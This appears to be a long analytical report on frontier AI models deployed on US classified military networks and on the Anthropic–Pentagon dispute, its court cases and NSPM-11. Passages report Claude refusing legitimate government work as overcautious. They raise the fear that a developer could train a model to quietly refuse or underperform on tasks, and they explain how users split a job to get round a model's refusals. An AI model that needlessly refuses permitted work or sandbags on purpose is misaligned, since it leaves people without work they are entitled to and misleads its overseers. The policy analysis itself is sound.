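Employees forced Google out of military work in 2018, and the effect outlasted the Project Maven contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, writes that the company became wary of any project for the American defence industry, and its pledge on weapons stood for more than six years. Other companies did not follow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept a contract to supply the Army with headsets when employees protested against it in 2019.

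Google was also free to drop the pledge, and in February 2025 it removed it from its published principles. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. OpenAI kept its bans on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity projects with DARPA. Neither company needed anyone else's consent, because a published principle, unlike a contract, gives outsiders no right to enforce it.

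Google employees protested again in 2026, over an agreement that lets the Pentagon use the company's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the 2018 figure. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Its 2018 promise had covered its own conduct, but the new agreement only expresses a wish about how the Pentagon will act. It states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon.

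Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said the employees were in a weaker position because layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace and Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. Management could also argue, as it could not in 2018, that OpenAI, xAI and others had already accepted similar terms.

The other reading is that a refusal only changes the supplier. Palantir's success supports this reading, as does what happened after Anthropic refused such terms in 2026. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, with no operational impact. Palantir's product depends on such replacements working, so the claim of no impact needs better evidence than Sankar's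 word.

This reading fits 2026 better than 2018. Cukor had to find another company and persuade it to build what he wanted, and no public record shows how much time he lost. OpenAI and Google then reversed their policies, which made two of the strongest developers possible suppliers and the next company's refusal easier to work around. A company that keeps its restrictions loses bargaining power each time another company drops one.

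Google's withdrawal therefore set a precedent mainly for Google, and only until 2025. The Pentagon now depends less on any one developer's consent. Sankar said that people who build applications on Maven can choose among models, including open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Once the Pentagon has a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer cannot withdraw it in response to a protest.

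## Putting commercial models on classified networks

Developers can lose control of closed models as well as open-weight ones. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private, and most customers use the models over the internet. But a classified network needs its own copy of the weights. Once an agency has that copy, the developer may be unable to monitor its use, repair it or switch it off. Installation is also slow, and in 2026 some analysts with the highest clearances had older models than the public did.

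### From the laboratory to a secret network

To handle classified data, a model must run in a data centre authorised to hold it. The Pentagon grades cloud computing services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data. Level 6 covers data up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. Level 7 is "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense. Companies keep their classified clouds physically separate from their ordinary data centres. Intelligence agencies mostly run their classified models on Amazon's classified cloud.

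The developer and its staff need clearances too. The best evidence on this and the later steps comes from Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk, because each side could challenge the other's facts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. When a model is finished, Anthropic hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Officials must approve the model before anyone uses it in operations.

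A newly installed model has no access to new intelligence, such as the day's intercepts. Integrators such as Palantir write the software that connects it to an agency's files. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches a library of documents that she is cleared to read. It passes the relevant ones to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems delete the exchange when the session ends.

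The method keeps secrets out of the weights. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the software company Unstructured, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the real names of agents in China. With separate libraries, the model has no documents about China to draw on when she asks. An agency can also delete a document from a library, which avoids having to make a trained model forget it. But the protection depends on how well the libraries are kept separate, and German notes that the Pentagon has reportedly discussed training models on secret data.

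The installed copy of the model never changes. A developer can't patch it like ordinary software, so an update means training a new model to replace it and repeating the tests.

### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to behave well, runs software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The training still works on a classified network because its effects are in the weights, but the detection software mostly does not work there. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy is only a contractual promise. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the company can influence how its models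 operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment".

A developer can notice a customer using its public service to plan a crime and close the account, but on a classified network only the government can catch its own staff misusing a model, and only if someone there reads the monitoring scores. If outside researchers find a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the developer can quickly add a filter to its public service, but the classified copy stays vulnerable until the government installs its own filter or a new model passes the government's tests. The developer's lack of access also makes Dario Amodei's statement that he did not know what part Claude had played in the Minab strike more plausible.

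The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. At a May 2026 hearing, judges were worried about a model whose workings nobody can inspect, and the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By August, government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation.

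OpenAI says it has kept more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a February deal for classified networks under which the company runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers, programs that check how people use the model.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers |
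| Developer's staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Where the model runs | Platforms of partners such as Palantir | Cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| Permitted uses | Set by a usage policy that bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons |

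If this works as described, OpenAI can check for itself whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms, something Anthropic could not do. But this is OpenAI's own account, published the day after the deal, when the company was under pressure to explain why it had signed. The account does not cover how a warning from a classifier would leave a secret network, or what a cleared researcher who saw a violation could tell colleagues without clearances. The Pentagon's position is also odd, because a supplier that runs and updates the filters on a live classified system has more power to interfere with operations than Anthropic ever had.

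### The contracts, from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models at Level 6. Anthropic supplied the models, Palantir the software and an accredited environment, and Amazon the cloud. Few companies had Level 6 accreditation, and Anthropic avoided building a data centre for secret work by working through two that did. Microsoft had announced GPT-4 for top-secret work six months earlier, but Federal News Network credits Anthropic with being the first AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems. In March 2026, Anthropic told a court that Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model on those systems. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI was understood to have been cleared by then as well, but this does not mean its models were in use.

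The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. The public version sometimes refused to work with secret documents because it had been trained to be careful with sensitive material. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) said the new models would "refuse less" and better understand intelligence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. It also said they had undergone the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models, but gave no results.

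The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. So some of the apparent leniency towards spy agencies corrects for a model that is too cautious for legitimate government work. Permission for offensive hacking is different, because Anthropic chose to allow the Pentagon something it would not allow the public.

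In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) describes their purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question. The announcement did not mention classified networks. Although the awards made the companies Pentagon suppliers, they did not give analysts with secret clearances access to the companies' models.

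GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, reached far more people. The website, which began with Google's Gemini, offers commercial chatbots to about 3 million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors for unclassified work only. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). These figures show how many people have tried the site more than how much they rely on it. In May the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months, an average of between 15 and 76 prompts per person.

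That May the Pentagon also announced agreements to put AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The U.S. Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the Pentagon over contract limits. The eight companies do different jobs, so the Pentagon has fewer alternatives for each job than the length of the list suggests. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, offer closed frontier models. Reflection is a start-up that makes open-source AI, according to DW, and Nvidia makes chips and open-weight models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds.

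The announcement gives no prices, models or dates, and its only term is that the Pentagon will use the technology for "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for the networks, while Federal News Network said it was unclear when anyone would be able to use the AI. OpenAI, unusually, has published some of its contract's wording.

### Why secret networks fall behind

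The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy told officials to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the instruction that this should be "a primary procurement criterion".

ChatGPT took much longer than the 30-day target to reach GenAI.mil, even though the site handles nothing classified. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February 2026 and in June promised a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. A supplier's first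 approval probably takes longer than its later updates, so the 30-day target may still be realistic for unclassified work.

A more basic problem for classified networks in 2026 was a shortage of chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprinted New York Times article from May, relies on unnamed current and former officials. They said the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that the classified clouds had too few of them. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies therefore had trouble testing or using models that were available to any paying customer. A White House spokesperson complained of "unverified claims" but would not discuss the shortage.

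Money alone could not quickly add computing capacity on classified networks. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed Congress's consent, and moved $800 million from other purposes to buy capacity sooner. But Grace Blackwell chips need a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and cloud companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to hold classified information. Agencies could do some work on unclassified networks in the meantime, but former officials warned that this risked exposing secrets. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also excluded the NSA. That spring the agency had Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available, but did not have the latest public version of ChatGPT.

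Most of the cost is in chips and data centres. The request for them was more than eleven times the combined $800 million ceiling of the four 2025 awards.

In the same month, the NSA's director, General Rudd, sent an internal email announcing a new task force to work out how agencies can safely install commercial models on the most secret networks of the Pentagon and the NSA. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises a Politico report on the task force, based on three unnamed people. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Politico's sources said that the immediate reason for creating it was the arrival of models that find software flaws faster than the best human hackers. The need for a task force suggests that Rudd's staff could not yet use such models routinely on their top-secret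 systems.

By September the situation had improved, at least for the military. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the negotiations that ended in the break with Anthropic, so he had good reason to praise its replacements. He did not name the versions, and it is unclear whether the intelligence agencies had them too.

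An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less impressed. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official mainly complained that GenAI.mil cannot connect to an email inbox or other software, and that it offered no way for the official to build agents. Yet the Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" there. Both accounts may be true if the Pentagon counts a chatbot with saved instructions as an agent. In that case, many government users had a recent model without the connections to other software that make it most useful.

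### What the contracts changed in the laboratories

For this work, developers now employ people they did not need when they sold only to the public. Anthropic has staff with Top Secret clearances, and in early 2025 it chose Thiyagu Ramasamy to lead its move into the public sector, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). OpenAI promised to provide cleared engineers and safety researchers. Former officials have also joined the industry. Paul Nakasone, who had headed the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such people know what agencies need and whom to call, but it is hard to show that any of them changed a company's decision.

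Special government versions of commercial models have become normal. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reported on Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government. How much companies adapt their models for these versions varies widely. Anthropic changed how Claude Gov handles classified material, while the Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" for planning, policy and administration, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

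Revenue explains little of this. Anthropic's two-year Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion, about 140 times as much. It also said that it had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

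The government's power over other customers is much harder to withstand. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* put the possible revenue loss from the wider government ban at billions of dollars.

Anthropic had leverage because it was hard to replace. On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 10 September, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off them. Whatever the merits of the dispute, he said, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

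The May agreements were meant to prevent this from happening again. Cyber Command is going further by building systems that let it swap one model for another, whoever made them. Its chief AI officer told Axios, in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), that operators might even want "an open-source made-in-China model". But a substitute is useful only if it runs on the chips an agency already has. Mythos could run on the older chips, and the contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising for the NSA in May left out the "any lawful use" clause.

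## Anthropic, the Pentagon and who sets limits on use

The NSA's contract does not contain the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused to accept from the rest of the Pentagon a few months earlier. The company had offered to drop most of its restrictions on military use but wanted to keep two. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave it three days to drop those too. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. One federal court has since ruled against the Pentagon and another for it, under different laws.

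### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute grew out of talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the autumn of 2025 about using Claude more widely by adding it to GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic that it must first remove all its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to remove all of them except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

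The weapons ban covered a system in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself. It did not cover software like Maven, where a commander approves each strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do this reliably, an objection that might no longer apply as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he thought the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

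Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Their tone was polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would now depart from a general rule.

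The US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports, which Anthropic submitted to the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The court record does not show whether the executive was asking about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job.

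### The deadline and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

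Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He allowed the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further than the president, writing that no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

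Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the risk came afterwards, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The determination was much narrower than his post, excluding Anthropic only from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems, directly or through contractors. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

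More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. The published terms allow all lawful purposes and bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

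That condition makes the limit weaker than Anthropic's. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can also change its own directive. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a looser policy later would not loosen the contract.

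The first published wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon relied mostly on existing laws to limit surveillance. Critics objected that these laws let agencies buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Within days OpenAI announced additional wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

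The revised wording covers much of what worried Anthropic about surveillance, but it leaves out information about Americans that a model gathers while looking for someone else, because that collection isn't deliberate. In a scathing memo to his staff about the deal, which the news site The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's technical safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

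The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI after treating Anthropic's as an attempt to seize a veto. The most likely reason is that OpenAI began by permitting all lawful uses and tied its weapons clause to the government's own rules, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some lawful uses. But Michael's "very close" email suggests that careful drafting might have resolved the difference.

Google and the other companies the Pentagon named in May then accepted its preferred wording. After Google left Maven in 2018, other companies were still free to set their own terms. By mid-2026, a company that wanted classified Pentagon work had to negotiate from a standard term its competitors had already accepted.

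### Who should decide?

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance. If Anthropic's unelected managers can forbid something that Congress allows, they have made a rule for the armed forces that voters cannot repeal. Several suppliers with different rules would add to the problem, since officers planning an operation would need to know which uses each supplier prohibited. No commander would want to call a supplier during an attack to ask for an exception, but Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

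The security argument does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. Only a developer knows in detail how it trained a model. A company that thought a military use immoral could train its next version to refuse the task, or to do it badly, and the Pentagon's tests might miss the change. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but that would soon be out of date. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the designation on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He pointed to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

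Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own product. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how the models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to certify an aircraft above a certain altitude without taking command of the air force.

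Anthropic argues that limiting use to what is lawful protects people from surveillance less than it used to. American privacy law mostly restricts how the government collects information and leaves it much freer to analyse what it can buy. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones. Finding everyone who attended a certain protest, working out where they live and writing a profile of each would once have needed a large staff, so the cost protected people even where the law did not. With a model, the agency could do most of that work in an afternoon without breaking the law.

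Anthropic also claims a seller's ordinary freedom to decline a sale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. He contrasted that choice with the supply-risk designation, which the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.

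The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy Claude, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The accountability argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to end a contract whose terms it dislikes, but no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

The security argument could justify a wider ban, but it applies to every developer that keeps its training secret. In California the government's lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that the government did not trust the company. Yet the government can plan more easily around a supplier that writes its objections into a contract than around one that accepts every term and keeps its objections to itself.

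### Contracts, safeguards and statutes

Anthropic's two limits existed only in contracts, and the company had no way to detect a breach on a classified network. Suppliers that run the service themselves are better placed to enforce limits, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit. But any contract covers only one company's products, so an agency barred from using Claude for a task can use another model instead.

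Trained refusals do work on a classified network, but they are crude. A model asked to find connections among 500 phone numbers cannot verify whether a judge has approved the investigation. A user can also split the job into pieces that each look harmless to get around a refusal.

A statute binds an agency whichever company's model it uses. Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before buying data that they would need a warrant to collect, or require a person to approve every lethal strike. Legislation would also meet the objection that unelected managers are making rules for the military. But secrecy weakens statutes in this field, because people rarely learn that an agency has used a model to study them and so rarely have the chance to sue.

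An "any lawful use" clause limits an agency only as much as the law does. Congress has written detailed rules for searching intercepted messages, and the software logs each query, so a developer that accepts the clause gives up fairly little control there. Far fewer rules cover profiles built from purchased data, and the main limit on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can change. Anthropic's two limits covered these last two areas, where Congress had done the least.

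### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Each case concerns a separate designation, as Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010, for the Pentagon's national security systems | 2018, for information technology that federal agencies use |
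| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review such decisions |
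| Result | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California judgment

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. In August she ruled all three unlawful.

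Lin's reading of the statute depended on the word "adversary". Congress had passed the law because it feared attacks through a globalised supply chain, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin found that the law did not let Hegseth bar Anthropic from civilian agencies or tell contractors to stop unrelated business with it. She also found no sign in the record that the Pentagon had considered a less intrusive measure.

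For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without them. Much of Anthropic's evidence came from Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the risk increased when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In the two years that the Pentagon had worked with the same two limits, it had granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and never called the limits a security risk.

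The government's lawyers weakened their own case by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if this were true, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation, so the company's refusal could not fully explain it. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

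Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it lost its right to compete for government work. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken fear that the company could disable an installed copy of Claude. But Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no part in the ban.

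### The appeals court's ruling

In the other case, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Claude in their defence work, even though Lin had blocked the other designation two weeks earlier.

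In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users, which the majority considered enough to support the finding of a risk.

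Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". The judges also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of studying every contractor's use of Claude. They saw no lasting harm from the missing notice, because the Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind.

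The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but disagreed about what had caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it one of the 2025 awards. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the clause.

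This is good evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which was the speech that concerned Lin. Amodei criticised the demand and refused it in the same statement on 26 February, so the timing alone cannot show which Hegseth was punishing. Michael complains about both in his memorandum. His email of 4 March supports Lin's reading because it shows that the private negotiations had not collapsed when the public punishment began.

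Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not address the question of speech. According to Bot Mutiny, she read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", as judges often do with lists. She concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Henderson thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

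Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate, which supports the majority's reading. But "any person" determines only who can pose a risk. If "manipulate" includes openly training a model to refuse some requests, the law covers every major developer, since all of them do this. It would then do little to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones, leaving that choice largely to the secretary.

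### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full appeals court to hear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

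Others have made similar criticisms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for important parts of its ruling, when Congress's discussions of the law point to a different kind of threat. The computer industry association CCIA warned its members about the breadth of the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its view was no surprise, since it had supported Anthropic in court, but its members include competitors of Anthropic that might have gained from the company's exclusion.

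The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such petitions.

Until the court acts, the § 4713 designation remains in force and bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them. The California judgment does not change this. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible. A victory for Anthropic would remove the designation but would not oblige the Pentagon to become a customer again.

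The NSA's continued use of Anthropic's models makes the designation harder to defend. Lin noted that the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its Mythos model within weeks of calling the company a threat. The government could answer that it had no equally good substitute for Mythos, but that would be an argument for accepting the risk, whereas Hegseth had found that no measure short of exclusion was enough.

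### From one contract to a presidential memorandum

While the cases were in court, the White House applied the Pentagon's position more widely. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It bars vendors from disabling or altering AI systems that national security agencies use. It also provides for terminating contracts over a "pattern of conduct", allows waivers of up to a year, and has a classified annex.

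NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but the framework that accompanied his memorandum put limits on the agencies. For example, they could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or remove human control from the decision to use nuclear weapons. For other risky uses, agencies had to assess the dangers and keep people in charge. NSPM-11's provisions on vendors address a different danger, that a company might interfere with the government.

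A government could sensibly forbid its agencies to misuse AI and its suppliers to sabotage it. The change matters because an agency with an "any lawful use" clause no longer faces the restrictions in a developer's usage policy, which under NSM-25 applied alongside the president's. More therefore depends on the rules that the executive sets for itself and can revoke.

Thayer argues for the designation on the grounds that an army cannot plan around software its supplier may switch off. This is also the best argument for the rule on vendors, and a general rule announced in advance is fairer than a punishment improvised for one company. Anthropic could accept a ban on disabling installed models, since it says it cannot disable them.

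The ban on altering systems is more awkward, because OpenAI alters the system each time it updates the classifiers on its classified service. A sensible reading would allow changes that the agency has approved, but then a developer would need the agency's consent to tighten its safeguards, and might have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous flaw.

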